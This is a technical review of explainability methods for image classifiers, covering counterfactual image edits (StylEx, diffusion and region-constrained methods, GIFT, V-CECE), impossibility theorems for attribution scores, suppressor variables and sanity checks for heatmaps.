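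Without the first term, the program could return a picture that the classifier still labels "zebra", and we would learn nothing about what the decision depends on. Without the second, it could return any photograph of a horse, which would differ from the zebra picture in pose, light and background as well as hide.

These two terms still permit a useless solution, an adversarial example, in which noise too faint for people to see flips the output. The model assigns it the new class and it is extremely close to the original, so a search that only minimises the formula will tend to find it. *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues, 2022) therefore adds a third requirement, realism. *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (Väth, Frühwald and colleagues, 2023) states it more strictly, requiring the edited picture to be a realistic example of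 the target class. A zebra with invisible noise fails that test because it is not a realistic horse. Most methods enforce realism by using a generative model to make the edits.

In the zebra example, such a search would distinguish two networks that have the same heatmap. In network A, "zebra" beats "horse" by 4 to 3, and fading the stripes to just under half their strength is enough for "horse" to win. The search would therefore return a zebra with faded stripes for A but not for B, which ignores stripes.

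### Swapping patches between pictures

*Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (Goyal, Wu and colleagues, 2019) describes an early method that generates no new pictures. The method starts from two photographs, one that the network labels as class c and one that it labels as class c′. In the paper's bird classifier, a late convolutional layer represents each photograph as a 7 by 7 grid of cells, with 512 activations per cell. The method copies the activations of one cell in the second photograph into one cell of the first and runs the rest of the network. It tries all 49 × 49 = 2,401 pairs of cells, keeps the replacement that raises the score for c′ the most, and repeats until the network outputs c′.

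The program shows the user both photographs with the two regions marked. For a crested auklet and a red-faced cormorant, it marked the beaks, meaning that giving the auklet the cormorant's beak would have shifted the network's prediction towards "cormorant". A heatmap for "crested auklet" might also have marked the crown and neck, which look alike in both birds.

It took 5.3 swaps on average to change the network's output to a similar species, and 7.4 to change it to a species chosen at random. The marked regions lay on the bird 97 per cent of the time, but they covered the same body part in both photographs only 20 per cent of the time. In one failure, the program replaced a bird's head with another bird's long legs. The choice of second photograph also matters somewhat. With different photographs of the same target species, the program picked the same cell in the first photograph 78 per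 cent of the time.

Like a prototype, a swapped patch doesn't show whether a beak's colour or its shape made the difference. The combined picture that Goyal and colleagues show is also only an illustration, because they swap activations inside the network, which never processes that picture.

### Editing one attribute at a time

Lang, Gandelsman and colleagues (2021) built StylEx, described in *Explaining in Style*, partly because heatmaps are poor at explaining properties without a fixed location, such as size. StylEx trains a generative network to change visible attributes one at a time. An encoder compresses a photograph into a short code, and a generator rebuilds it from the code and the classifier's output. The generator contains numbers called style coordinates, many of which each control one visible attribute, such as how far a mouth is open.

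Training rewards the generator for producing realistic pictures and rebuilding the original accurately. It also penalises any difference between the classifier's outputs on the original and rebuilt pictures, so that the generator keeps the details the classifier uses.

The program then shifts each coordinate up and down on a set of photographs and averages the change in the class score. It keeps the coordinate with the largest effect, sets aside the photographs that this coordinate explains, and repeats the search on the rest. For a classifier of cats and dogs, the top attributes included eye shape and whether the ears were pointed or dropped. For a classifier of perceived age, the top attribute was glasses. Adding glasses to a face does not make the person older, and Lang and colleagues stress that an edited picture shows how the classifier's output changes, not how the true label would.

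On 1,000 random pictures per task, changing up to ten attributes flipped the output for 93.9 per cent of faces in the age task and 91.2 per cent of leaves in a plant disease task, but for only 25.0 per cent of cats and dogs. Changing forty attributes flipped 94 per cent of the cats and dogs, but an explanation with forty parts is long. When Lang and colleagues trained the generator without the classifier, the figure for leaves fell to 58.2 per cent. For retinal photographs it fell from 100 per cent to zero, because the generator drew only healthy eyes. An explanation can therefore miss a property because the generator never learned to draw it.

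Augustin and colleagues object that StylEx needs a new generator for every classifier, so explaining several large models takes a great deal of computation. They also object that nobody had shown it to work on a dataset as varied as ImageNet.

### Edits by diffusion models

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from pictures in many small steps, and it can generate a new picture by starting from pure noise. Augustin and colleagues start from the photograph they want to explain. They add noise until it is halfway to pure noise, which preserves its rough layout, and then let the diffusion model clean it up. At every step they push the picture in the direction

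C₁ × (direction that raises the target class score) − C₂ × (direction that increases the distance from the original)

with both directions scaled to length 1. The classifier has never processed noisy pictures, so the program computes both directions on the diffusion model's current estimate of the clean picture. One diffusion model serves any classifier of similar pictures. In one example, a photograph of a chimpanzee became a gorilla in much the same pose, and the classifier gave it a probability of 0.98.

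This procedure failed for ordinary classifiers because their gradients are noisy, which left the edits almost invisible. Augustin and colleagues added a second classifier, trained to resist adversarial examples, whose gradients correspond better to visible features. At each step, if the robust classifier's gradient points too far from that of the classifier under study, the program adjusts it to lie within a fixed angle of that gradient. The edits became visible, but they now depend on the second classifier as well as the one the user wants to understand.

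Farid and colleagues report that the helper did distort the explanations, and they replace it with a filter. Some diffusion models can generate a requested class, so they contain an estimate of which changes make a picture look more like that class. For each patch, the filter keeps the classifier's gradient only if it points in a similar direction to this estimate. Only the classifier's gradient now pushes the picture towards the new class. However, if a classifier relied on a watermark to recognise horses, the filter might remove the evidence of that shortcut, because the diffusion model would probably not associate watermarks with horses.

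### Keeping the edit in one place

An edit that flips the class can still leave the reason unclear. Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint*, show a photograph of a jay that an earlier method turned into a "bulbul". The method had changed the bird's head and feathers, the texture of the branch and even the copyright caption. They therefore allow changes only inside a region R and require every pixel outside it to stay the same:

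(1 − R) ⊙ x′ = (1 − R) ⊙ x

This method uses the classifier to guide inpainting towards the target class, whereas inpainting for heatmaps removes evidence. The generator is a Schrödinger bridge, a relative of diffusion models that learns to turn a damaged image directly into a complete one. The unmasked surroundings stay visible throughout, so the classifier's gradients are more useful than they would be on an image full of noise.

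The region to edit can come from a heatmap. The program runs Integrated Gradients, adds up the absolute attribution values within small square cells, and keeps the cells with the highest totals until they cover, for example, 10 per cent of the picture. The heatmap determines where to edit, and the edit shows what content there would change the classifier's decision.

Sobieski and colleagues tested this by turning pictures of zebras into sorrels (chestnut horses) and vice versa. Editing 10 per cent of the picture changed the predicted class 94.7 per cent of the time, against 47 to 88 per cent for five earlier methods without a region limit. The edited pictures scored 8.0 on a measure of realism that compares them with the originals, where lower is better and the best earlier score was 33.1. Part of that gain comes from leaving most of each picture unchanged.

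Users can also choose the region. In a photograph of lemons among other fruit, the program edited only the lemons, and making them more orange changed the output to "orange". In another picture, turning one of two cucumbers into a zucchini was enough to change the output to "zucchini". Because the program edits only the chosen region, the cause of the new output must lie there, but several properties of the region can still change together.

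*Simple Localized Counterfactuals for Visual Explanation* (2026) finds the region to change during the edit. The method first edits the whole picture for at most 25 steps and records where the gradients were strongest. It turns this record into a soft mask, then starts a second edit inside the mask. Both edits change an autoencoder's compressed code of the picture rather than its pixels. On 100 images of zebras and sorrels, pixel edits and masked edits of the code both flipped the class 99 per cent of the time, but the pixel edits looked like artefacts, while the masked edits produced recognisable changes such as stripes. A variant uses a sparse autoencoder to limit the number of changed traits. On photographs of faces, though, the edited pictures were mostly less realistic than those of Sobieski and colleagues.

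### From edited pictures to a rule

A counterfactual image explains one decision, so a user who wants to know how the classifier works in general has to compare many. *Global Counterfactual Directions* (Sobieski and Biecek, 2024) found single directions in a generator's latent space that produce counterfactual images for an entire dataset, though somebody still has to describe in words what each direction changes.

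*GIFT* (Zablocki, Gerard and colleagues, 2024) automatically puts explanations into words and then tests them, in four stages. First, an existing counterfactual method edits a sample of pictures until the classifier changes its output. Second, a vision-language model describes the difference between each original and its edited version, for example that a red metal ball became brown. That description fits several rules, because the classifier might be detecting red objects, red metal objects or the absence of brown ones. Third, a language model receives all the descriptions, with the classifier's outputs before and after each edit, and proposes rules that would account for them. The language model has no access to the classifier itself.

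The fourth stage checks the proposals. A vision-language model decides which test pictures contain the proposed concept, and the program discards concepts that hardly correlate with the classifier's output. For the rest, an image editor removes the concept from the pictures that contain it and adds it to the others. If M is 1 when the classifier outputs the class and 0 otherwise, the effect on one picture is

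M(with the concept) − M(without the concept)

The average over all pictures is the *causal concept effect*, which runs from −1 to 1. What Zablocki and colleagues call the probability of necessary and sufficient cause counts only the pictures where the output changed in the expected direction. Suppose 40 of 100 pictures contain the concept. Removing it turns the output off in 25 pictures, and adding it to the others turns the output on in 42 but off in 1. The probability of necessary and sufficient cause is (25 + 42) / 100 = 67 per cent, and the causal concept effect is (25 + 42 − 1) / 100 = 66 per cent. A large gap between the two measures means that the concept pushes some pictures towards the class and others away from it.

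Zablocki and colleagues trained 12 classifiers on computer-generated scenes of simple objects, each to detect one rule, such as "there is a yellow rubber object". Without being given the rules, GIFT ranked the correct one first for 11 of the 12 classifiers. For the yellow rubber object, the causal concept effect was 67.2 per cent with a convolutional network and 71.7 per cent with a vision transformer. With perfect edits, a perfect classifier would score 100 per cent on scenes that allow only one such object, so the lower figures probably reflect failed edits and scenes with several matching objects as well as the classifier's behaviour. "Metal object", another correct rule, reached only 24.2 per cent with the convolutional network. The ranking is therefore more informative than any single score.

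GIFT failed on a convolutional network trained to detect red metal objects. It proposed "red object" (an effect of 42.9 per cent) and "metal object" (11.6 per cent) separately. When the researchers combined the two by hand, the effect rose to 61.6 per cent.

The driving example is closer to a real audit. Earlier researchers had trained a classifier to decide from a car's front camera whether the car can turn right, and had deliberately taught it to output "cannot turn right" whenever there were vehicles in the left lane. GIFT's three strongest explanations for "cannot turn right" were dense traffic (a causal concept effect of 51 per cent), dense traffic in the left lane (45 per cent) and dense traffic close to the car (27 per cent). The second is the planted shortcut. A language model that had to guess possible biases without the counterfactual pairs did not list the left lane. The top score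 for dense traffic is hard to interpret, because an editor that adds dense traffic will often put cars in the left lane too.

On a classifier of old and young faces, the last stage showed that editing a receding hairline, the single concept most strongly correlated with "old", had a causal concept effect of only 2.0 per cent. Glasses correlated less strongly but had an effect of 11.5 per cent. Combining glasses with wrinkles on the forehead and around the eyes raised the effect to 26.8 per cent, so the classifier seems to use several signs of age together.

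### Choosing the next edit from the last result

In GIFT, people revise the rules, as with the red metal object. Zablocki and colleagues suggest that a language model could receive the measured effects and propose better rules in a loop, but they leave this to future work.

*V-CECE* (Spanos, Lymperaiou and colleagues, 2025) automates part of such a loop. The program lists the objects in a picture and in the most similar picture of the target class. It then finds the set of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns the first list into the second with the smallest total distance, as measured in a dictionary of related words. A vision-language model receives the picture and chooses the next edit, an image generator carries it out, and the classifier labels the result. If the label has not changed, the vision-language model receives the edited picture and chooses again. It can respond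 to how the picture has changed, but it can only choose from the computed edits and cannot propose a new attribute.

Spanos and colleagues tested whether classifiers respond to edits that a person can name. On driving scenes, these edits changed the decisions of convolutional networks 84.8 to 88.9 per cent of the time, and image quality fell as edits accumulated. White-box methods, which use the classifier's internals to optimise the image, change the decision for nearly every image. Spanos and colleagues conclude that these networks do not reason in human terms, but the result is only weak evidence for this, because an edit such as inserting a pedestrian could also fail if the pedestrian looks wrong.

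### Was it the edit that the explanation names?

If editing an image changes the model's output, something the edit altered must have affected the decision. It is harder to establish whether that was the property a person would name.

Editing even a small region may change several properties at once. Turning a cat's snout into a tiger's, for example, changes both colour and pattern. One way to separate two properties is to edit each without the other. In GIFT's test of a classifier for red metal objects, removing red objects changed the output, but inserting red objects that were not metal did not, so red alone is not enough. Such a comparison needs an editor that can change the colour and keep the material, and Zablocki and colleagues acknowledge that they have to assume the editor leaves other concepts largely unchanged.

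The generator or its helpers may also supply the content of an edit. Väth and colleagues tested this by applying Augustin and colleagues' method to an untrained network with random weights, whose gradients carry no information about any class. Other classifiers still assigned 14 to 23 per cent of the edited pictures to the target class. When Väth and colleagues removed the helper classifier, the figure fell to between 0 and 4 per cent, so the animals had come from the helper. They recommend discarding every edited picture that the classifier under study does not assign to the target class. This check would have removed all the pictures for the random network, but it cannot show how much of an accepted edit came from the helper. Spanos and colleagues use one general-purpose generator, not trained on the data in question. Its biases remain, but they are the same for every classifier.

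Small edits may act as adversarial examples, so Väth and colleagues had other classifiers label the edited pictures. For ConvNeXt, an accurate convolutional network, the edits produced the target class 95 per cent of the time, but the other trained classifiers assigned that class to only 28 to 54 per cent of the pictures. Without the helper, ConvNeXt still output the target class for 83 per cent, while the other classifiers did so for only 1 to 20 per cent. The others assigned the target class to most of the pictures (66 to 76 per cent) only when the edits were made for a network trained to resist adversarial examples, and that network's accuracy on ordinary pictures was 57.9 per cent, compared with 87.8 per cent for ConvNeXt.

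Väth and colleagues do not count low agreement against the counterfactual method, because the edits did change the classifier's decision and may reveal that it relies on features that have little to do with the class. On this view, an adversarial example is a faithful explanation with no content a person can use. The practical danger is that a reader mistakes a harmless visible change in the picture for the cause. Spanos and colleagues give the example of a generator that adds a blob resembling a bus, where nobody can tell whether the classifier detected a bus or reacted to the changed pixels.

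Finally, different edits to the same picture can flip the classifier's decision. Sobieski and colleagues changed a classifier's output from "cat" to "tiger" by editing only the paws and, separately, by editing only the snout. Network A would also output "horse" if the outline became more than twice as strong while the stripes stayed the same. Fading the stripes is the smaller change, so the closeness term favors it, but which change counts as smaller depends on how the program measures distance. A single counterfactual image therefore shows one change that would have been enough to flip the decision, and the classifier may be equally sensitive to others.

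One solution is to generate several edits for each picture. StylEx does this by listing attributes and testing them separately or together. For one leaf, three edits each had a small effect, and only combining them changed the output from "sick" to "healthy". The variety of edits is harder to check for diffusion methods. Väth and colleagues list variety as a property of a good explanation but did not measure it, because doing so would have required rerunning the whole procedure many times for every photograph.

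## What can be proved about importance scores

Readers of heatmaps often try to predict, from the importance scores alone, how a classifier will respond to a counterfactual image, which is a changed version of the original. If the stripes have a high importance score for "zebra", they expect fainter stripes to lower the classifier's zebra output. If a watermark's importance score is near zero, they expect removing it to leave the output the same. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques et al., 2022) proves that a widely used family of attribution methods, which includes Integrated Gradients, cannot in general support such predictions.

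### Completeness and linearity

The proof covers every attribution method with two properties. One is *completeness*, which Integrated Gradients has: the scores add up to the change in output from the baseline. Here the baseline may also be a whole training set, in which case its average output counts:

Σⱼ scoreⱼ = f(x) − E[f(X)], with X drawn from the baseline

The other is *linearity*. If a model is separable, meaning that it is a sum of functions that each depend on one feature, f(x) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …, then each feature must get the score it would get if its function were the whole model.

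Integrated Gradients and SHAP are both linear and complete. SHAP, a popular relative of the Shapley–Shubik method, fills in absent features with values from other examples.

Covering regions one at a time is not a complete method. In the earlier model that outputs the smaller of two inputs, 1 and 3, removing either input lowers the output from 1 to 0, so each input scores 1 and the total is 2 instead of 1. Grad-CAM is not complete either, because it sets negative totals to zero. The theorem does not apply to these methods, but that is not evidence that they do better.

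### Same score, opposite behaviour

Two functions that behave differently can receive the same importance score, even with only one feature. Let the baseline be 0 and the actual input 1. The function f(x) = x rises steadily, while g rises to 2 at the midpoint and then falls, with g(x) = 4x up to ½ and 3 − 2x after that. Both equal 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so completeness forces the feature's score to be 1 for both. Integrated Gradients computes this score by averaging the slopes along the path. The slope of f is 1 throughout, and the slope of g is 4 over the first half and −2 over the second, which also averages 1.

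Two functions can also get different scores even though they are identical around the input. An example is f and the function h, which equals 3x − 1 up to ½ and equals f above ½.

| | f | g | h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output at the baseline, 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Output at the input, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Score of the feature | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Slope at the input | 1 | −2 | 1 |
| Output if the input rises to 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 1.1 |

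A reader who takes a score of 1 to mean "more of this raises the output" is right about f but wrong about g. The plain gradient at the input, which is neither complete nor dependent on a baseline, distinguishes f from g but not from h. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient always detects whether the output is sensitive to a small enough change in a feature. It can fail for larger changes, as in the earlier example of a score that has levelled off.

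### The theorem and its assumptions

Bilodeau and colleagues make the claim general by treating the reader of a heatmap as someone conducting a statistical test. The reader wants to know how the output behaves when feature j moves by up to a distance δ from its actual value and everything else stays fixed. The reader must choose between two hypotheses, for example "the output stays constant" and "the output rises". The reader sees only the scores and chooses "rises" with a probability that depends on them.

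*Specificity* is the probability of correctly keeping to "constant", and *sensitivity* is the probability of correctly declaring "rises". Both are worst cases over all the models in a class that behave in the given way. Someone who ignores the heatmap and declares "rises" 30 per cent of the time has a specificity of 0.7 and a sensitivity of 0.3, and for any such guesser the two add up to 1. The theorem is that, for every complete and linear method and every rule for reading the scores,

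specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

The proof extends the example of f and g. For any behaviour near the input and any number s, the class contains a model with that behaviour in which feature j has the score s. We can construct it by changing the function somewhere away from the input until the difference from the baseline equals s. This works for a picture with thousands of pixels because, by linearity, pixels that the model ignores have a score of zero, so feature j receives the whole total. The class therefore contains a "constant" model and a "rises" model with identical scores. Judging from the scores, a reader who declares "rises" with probability p for one model does the same for the other, and so is right with probability 1 − p for the "constant" model and p for the "rises" model.

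The argument rests on two assumptions. First, feature j must be able to vary around its actual value, and the baseline must include values outside the range of changes the reader asks about. A black baseline does this for any pixel that is not nearly black itself. Second, the model class must be rich enough to combine any behaviour near the input with a function made of two straight pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size can do this. Bilodeau and colleagues extend the result from single features to groups, so it also covers regions such as a flank or a watermark.

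The paper applies the theorem to shortcut detection, among other tasks. If the features are the pixels of a watermark on an X-ray, the scores are not guaranteed to show whether changing those pixels would change the diagnosis. The paper also cites a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on patients' measured survival. The theorem shows that this inference is not justified in general, although the conclusion may still be true.

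### Trained networks

The theorem concerns the worst case, so it does not establish whether, or how often, Integrated Gradients misleads people about typical trained networks. Training might rarely produce a network that behaves like g between a black picture and a photograph. Bilodeau and colleagues acknowledge that structure in the training data or the learning algorithm could make the scores more informative in practice. If the model is known to be linear, the scores recover its behaviour exactly.

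Even simple models can produce errors. Bilodeau and colleagues study functions of the form axⁿ − x, where a is drawn at random from a standard normal distribution. For n = 2, suppose the input is 1 and the baseline values have a mean of 0 and a mean square of 0.75. The score is then (a − 1) − 0.75a = a/4 − 1, while the slope at the input is 2a − 1. When a is between ½ and 4, the score is negative even though raising the input raises the output. About 31 per cent of random draws fall in that range. For the whole family of functions, Bilodeau and colleagues prove an error rate between 25 and 50 per cent.

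They also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, three of them made up of small images (handwritten digits, clothing and everyday objects). For 20 test examples per dataset, they varied one feature at a time by up to a tenth of its range and recorded whether the output rose and whether it varied much. Scores from Integrated Gradients and SHAP predicted these results hardly better than chance on almost every dataset. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better than chance on tabular data, but every method was close to chance on images.

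These experiments used ordinary trained networks, so they are better evidence about practice than the theorem is. But the image experiments tested single pixels, sampled ten at a time, and a small change to one pixel barely affects a classifier's output. The results are strong evidence against reading individual pixel scores as predictions, but weaker evidence against using a heatmap to learn about regions, as people do.

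### Features that cancel noise

Another group of results concerns features that a good model needs although they carry no information about the label. Statisticians call them *suppressor variables*. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, start from a label z that is either 1 or −1 and two measurements:

x₁ = z + noise, x₂ = the same noise

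The best model is x₁ − x₂, which recovers z exactly. If z is −1 and the noise is 3, then x₁ is 2, x₂ is 3 and the output is −1. With a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients gives x₁ a score of 2 and x₂ a score of −3. The score for x₂ is larger in absolute terms, even though x₂ alone does not help predict the label.

Something similar could happen in a photograph where x₁ is the brightness of an animal's coat, x₂ is the brightness of the wall behind it, and the noise is the strength of the light. A classifier that has to tell pale coats from dark ones does better if it compares the coat with the wall. A heatmap would then highlight the wall, and a reader might wrongly conclude that the classifier had learned a shortcut from the background. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) mention lighting, weather and objects that partly hide the animal as possible suppressors in images in *Explainable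 AI needs formalization*.

Wilming and colleagues derived formulas for a more general version, in which the noise in the two features is only partly correlated. With a correlation of 0.8 and noise variances of 0.8 and 0.5, the best model's weights are about 0.70 for the informative feature and −0.71 for the suppressor. Gradients, Integrated Gradients, LIME, SHAP and Layer-wise Relevance Propagation all give the suppressor a nonzero score. This improves their results on the deletion test, because removing the suppressor makes the predictions worse.

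Counterfactuals have the same property. In the simple example, the smallest edit that moves the output from −1 to the boundary at 0 raises x₁ by ½ and lowers x₂ by ½. Half of the edit therefore changes x₂, which is pure noise and does not differ between the two labels.

A few methods do give the suppressor a score of zero. One scores each feature by its covariance with the model's output. In the simple example, the output equals z, which varies independently of the noise, so x₂ scores zero and x₁ does not. These methods need the training data as well as the model, and Wilming and colleagues proved their results for linear models. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) proposes a way to extend the idea to non-linear models.

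### Two questions about the same feature

One reply is that a score of zero for x₂ would misrepresent the function the model computes, because the model does use x₂. In the example with measurements 2 and 3, setting x₂ to zero changes the output from −1 to 2 and flips the label.

Haufe and colleagues question what "using" a feature means here. If somebody dims the lamp, the noise changes in both measurements, the model cancels it, and the output stays the same. The output changes only if somebody alters x₂ and leaves x₁ alone, which is possible in an image editor but not by changing the lamp. Both sides are right, because changing one entry of the input shows what the model's formula depends on, and changing the light in the room shows what its answers depend on in the world that produces the pictures.

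*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar split among versions of SHAP. The *interventional* version fills in absent features without regard to the known ones, while the *observational* version fills in values that are likely given the known ones. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict deaths within five years without giving it people's body mass index. The interventional version gave body mass index no importance, but the observational version gave it some, because it correlates with waist size and other features that the model did receive.

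The better version depends on the purpose. For a model of loan defaults, changing the features that the interventional version ranked highest lowered the predicted risk far more than changing those that the observational version ranked highest. In a simulation where 40 of 1,000 genes determined the response to a drug, the observational version found more of those genes. Chen and colleagues conclude that explanations of a model should usually be true to the model. The observational version still has the suppressor problem. Wilming and colleagues find that it gives x₂ a score, because learning x₂ changes the expected output once x₁ is known.

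If *faithfulness* means matching what the model computes, it therefore requires a score for x₂, but that score does not show that x₂ predicts the label. This mistaken inference is tempting in shortcut detection, where an auditor sees a highlighted wall or watermark and has to decide whether the model exploits it or cancels it. The heatmap alone cannot show which, because the same weights can do either with different data.

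It is uncertain how much this occurs in trained image networks. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs with a translucent watermark that was either linked to the class, equally common in both classes, or absent from the training pictures. If suppression had driven the scores, the watermark should have scored higher in networks trained with it in both classes than in networks trained without it. The training condition made almost no difference, and all five methods highlighted the watermark mainly because it is visually prominent.

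### Rankings of correlated features

In *The Attribution Impossibility* (May 2026), Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads proved that no ranking of features by importance, such as "stripes matter more than outline", can be faithful, stable and complete when the features are strongly correlated (collinear). They checked the proof in Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments step by step.

Here, a ranking of features is *faithful* if it puts feature j above feature k whenever the model gives j the higher score. It is *stable* if it stays the same for every model that the training procedure might produce, whatever the random starting point. It is *complete* if it orders every pair of features. This sense of *complete* is unrelated to scores adding up to a total.

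The proof is short. If two features, j and k, carry nearly the same information, training can produce one good model that relies more on j and another that relies more on k. A complete ranking must put one feature first, say j. Stability requires the same order for both models, but the second relies more on k. Caraker and colleagues call the existence of such pairs of models the Rashomon property, and the core theorem needs no other assumption.

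The argument is simple, so its importance depends on how often retraining reverses a ranking. For two interchangeable features, retraining reverses the order half the time. Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68 per cent of the 77 public datasets they surveyed. They recommend training the same kind of model 25 or more times and averaging the scores. Interchangeable features then tie, which gives up completeness but stops their order from flipping.

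Stripes and a horse-like outline almost always occur together in photographs of zebras, so repeated training might produce a network that relies mainly on stripes one time and one that relies mainly on the outline the next. A heatmap or concept score for one network may not hold for the other. The theorem matters when someone presents one network's ranking as a finding about zebras, or about every network trained on the same pictures. An audit of one deployed classifier does not require stability across retraining, so a faithful and complete ranking of its features is possible.

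Caraker and colleagues misread the earlier theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues as a proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, but Integrated Gradients has both.

### Regions with exact definitions

Researchers can avoid some of these difficulties by dropping scores and making claims that they can check directly. Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, define three kinds of pixel sets:

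- A *sufficient* set is enough to produce the original class when a mask hides every other pixel.
- A *necessary* set is one whose masking changes the class.
- A *complete* set is both sufficient and necessary (a third meaning of "complete").

Each set must also be minimal, meaning no smaller part of it meets the same condition. A stricter version requires the visible pixels to reproduce at least a chosen fraction of the original confidence.

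In one example, a standard network labelled a photograph "ladybug" with a confidence of 0.46. A small set of pixels was sufficient for that label, but adding at most 20 more pixels from the photograph changed it to "eft", a young newt. Hiding the complete set changed it to "leaf beetle". Showing more of the original picture does not always increase support for the original class, so a sufficient set guarantees the label only for that exact set and mask.

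Finding these sets exactly is co-NP-complete, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in all cases. Kelly and Chockler approximate them by ranking the pixels and working down the list. At each step, the program reveals the next pixel in a masked picture and hides the same pixel in the original. It stops when the revealed pixels produce the original class and the remaining ones no longer do. This takes about 6 seconds per picture on ResNet-50.

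The ranking can come from a heatmap. Across three networks and three datasets, the sufficient sets covered on average about 4 per cent of the picture with Kelly and Chockler's own ranking and 14 per cent with LIME's. With Grad-CAM's, the average ranged from about 5 per cent for ResNet-50 to about 61 per cent for a vision transformer. Reproducing the original confidence exactly took more than half the picture with every ranking. The heatmap only supplies a candidate region, and running the network confirms that the region has the stated effect.

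The sets still depend on what replaces the hidden pixels, which in these experiments was a constant value. They can also contain very weak evidence. For a photograph of a washbasin, the sufficient set kept the label, but with a confidence of 0.04, compared with 0.6 for the whole picture. The sets contain only locations, so networks A and B could share the same set, just as they share a heatmap.

### Asking the model directly

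Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding on a precise question first and then running the model many times to answer it. To find out whether an output depends on a pixel, the program tries n random changes within the allowed range and reports a dependence if any of them moves the output by more than a threshold ε. It never raises a false alarm. If the output can change by at most L for each unit of change in the input, the probability of detecting a real dependence is at least

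1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

For a threshold of 0.01, changes of up to 0.05 and L = 1, the bracket is 0.6, and five runs have a 92 per cent chance of detecting the dependence. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of pixels. For a watermark of ten pixels, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that a chance above 90 per cent takes roughly 20,000 runs. At the same rate, 20 pixels would take about 200 million.

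These figures are for the worst-case models in the class. For a real network, painting out a watermark may be enough to show that the network depends on it. An auditor can also reduce the work by varying one meaningful property, such as the colour of the stripes, instead of every pixel separately. GIFT tests models this way, by making edits and measuring their effects. Such tests show what content the model depends on as well as where it is, provided that each edit changes only the intended property.

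### Do the limits apply to concepts?

Concept scores often come from the same formulas as pixel scores. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) shows that methods such as ACE and CRAFT first find a set of concept vectors, then apply what is in effect an attribution method to the amount of each concept instead of to the pixels.

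The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also applies to concept scores if the method is complete and linear and the part of the network above the concepts is a rich non-linear function. Suppose the feature in the example of f and g is the amount of "striped" at a middle layer. Integrated Gradients gives "striped" a score of 1 for both functions, yet slightly more of the concept raises one output and lowers the other. Naming the feature makes the score easier to read but no better at predicting how the output will change. CRAFT's Sobol indices and TCAV's derivatives are not complete scores, so the theorem does not cover them, though each has its own limits.

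More can be proved about the importance of concepts in the penultimate layer of a standard classifier, because only a weighted sum remains between them and the class score. In network A, "striped" has an amount of 1 and a weight of 2, so Integrated Gradients gives it a score of 2. Halving the amount lowers the zebra score by 1, half of that importance score. Fel and colleagues prove that for such concepts, several attribution methods, including Integrated Gradients and occlusion, reach the best possible value on three faithfulness measures. *ConSim* (2025) relies on this result when it scores concepts by multiplying each amount by its gradient. The guarantee applies to the amounts of the concepts, but repainting the stripes in a photograph may change several of these amounts at once.

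A model with a linear last step can still use suppressors, since x₁ − x₂ is linear. Haufe and colleagues make this point about simple, supposedly transparent models. In a concept bottleneck model, a concept such as "dim light" could have a large weight just because it corrects the scores of other concepts.

The problem can also affect the concept vector when it comes from a linear classifier, as in TCAV. Suppose that stripes raise one activation, x₁, that brightness raises both x₁ and x₂, and that brightness varies widely. The classifier best separates pictures with stripes from those without along (1, −1), although adding stripes moves the activations along (1, 0). If a class score depends only on x₂, its gradient is (0, 1), and TCAV computes a sensitivity to stripes of −1 when the true sensitivity is 0.

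Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, avoid this by subtracting the average activations without the concept from the average activations with it, much as ConEx does. They compared this difference with a linear classifier's vector on pictures to which they had added a known concept, such as a timestamp on photographs of skin lesions, so they could measure the true direction. At every convolutional layer of one standard network, the difference of averages was closer to the true direction, while the classifier's vector separated the pictures better. A vector that sorts pictures well by "striped" can therefore poorly represent how adding stripes changes the network's activations.

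## Tests of heatmaps on models whose behaviour is known

Researchers usually don't know what a trained network relies on, so they have no known correct heatmap for comparison. They get around this by altering a network so that they know part of the correct answer in advance. They can erase what the network learned, cut it off from part of the image, or train it to rely on a cue they added. A good heatmap should then change, stay dark over the hidden part, or highlight the cue, respectively.

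### Destroying what the network learned

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) started from the minimal requirement that a heatmap explaining a trained network should look different once the learned weights are gone. An edge detector cannot meet this requirement because it computes outlines from the picture alone, yet its output looks strikingly like some popular heatmaps.

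The researchers' main test used a network trained on ImageNet and smaller ones trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They replaced the weights with random numbers, starting at the output layer and working down until nothing learned remained. After each step, they recomputed the heatmaps and compared them with the originals. The comparisons included the rank correlation between the pixel scores and structural similarity (SSIM), which measures how alike two pictures are in their local patterns of light and dark and equals 1 for identical pictures.

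The maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed, but those from Guided Backpropagation hardly did, even when every weight was random. This method computes the gradient but sets negative values to zero on the way back through the network, which makes the picture look cleaner. Selvaraju and colleagues had multiplied Grad-CAM's map by such a picture to make a tiger cat's stripes visible, and that combination also failed the test. The crisp stripes may therefore come mostly from the photograph rather than from anything the network learned about tiger cats.

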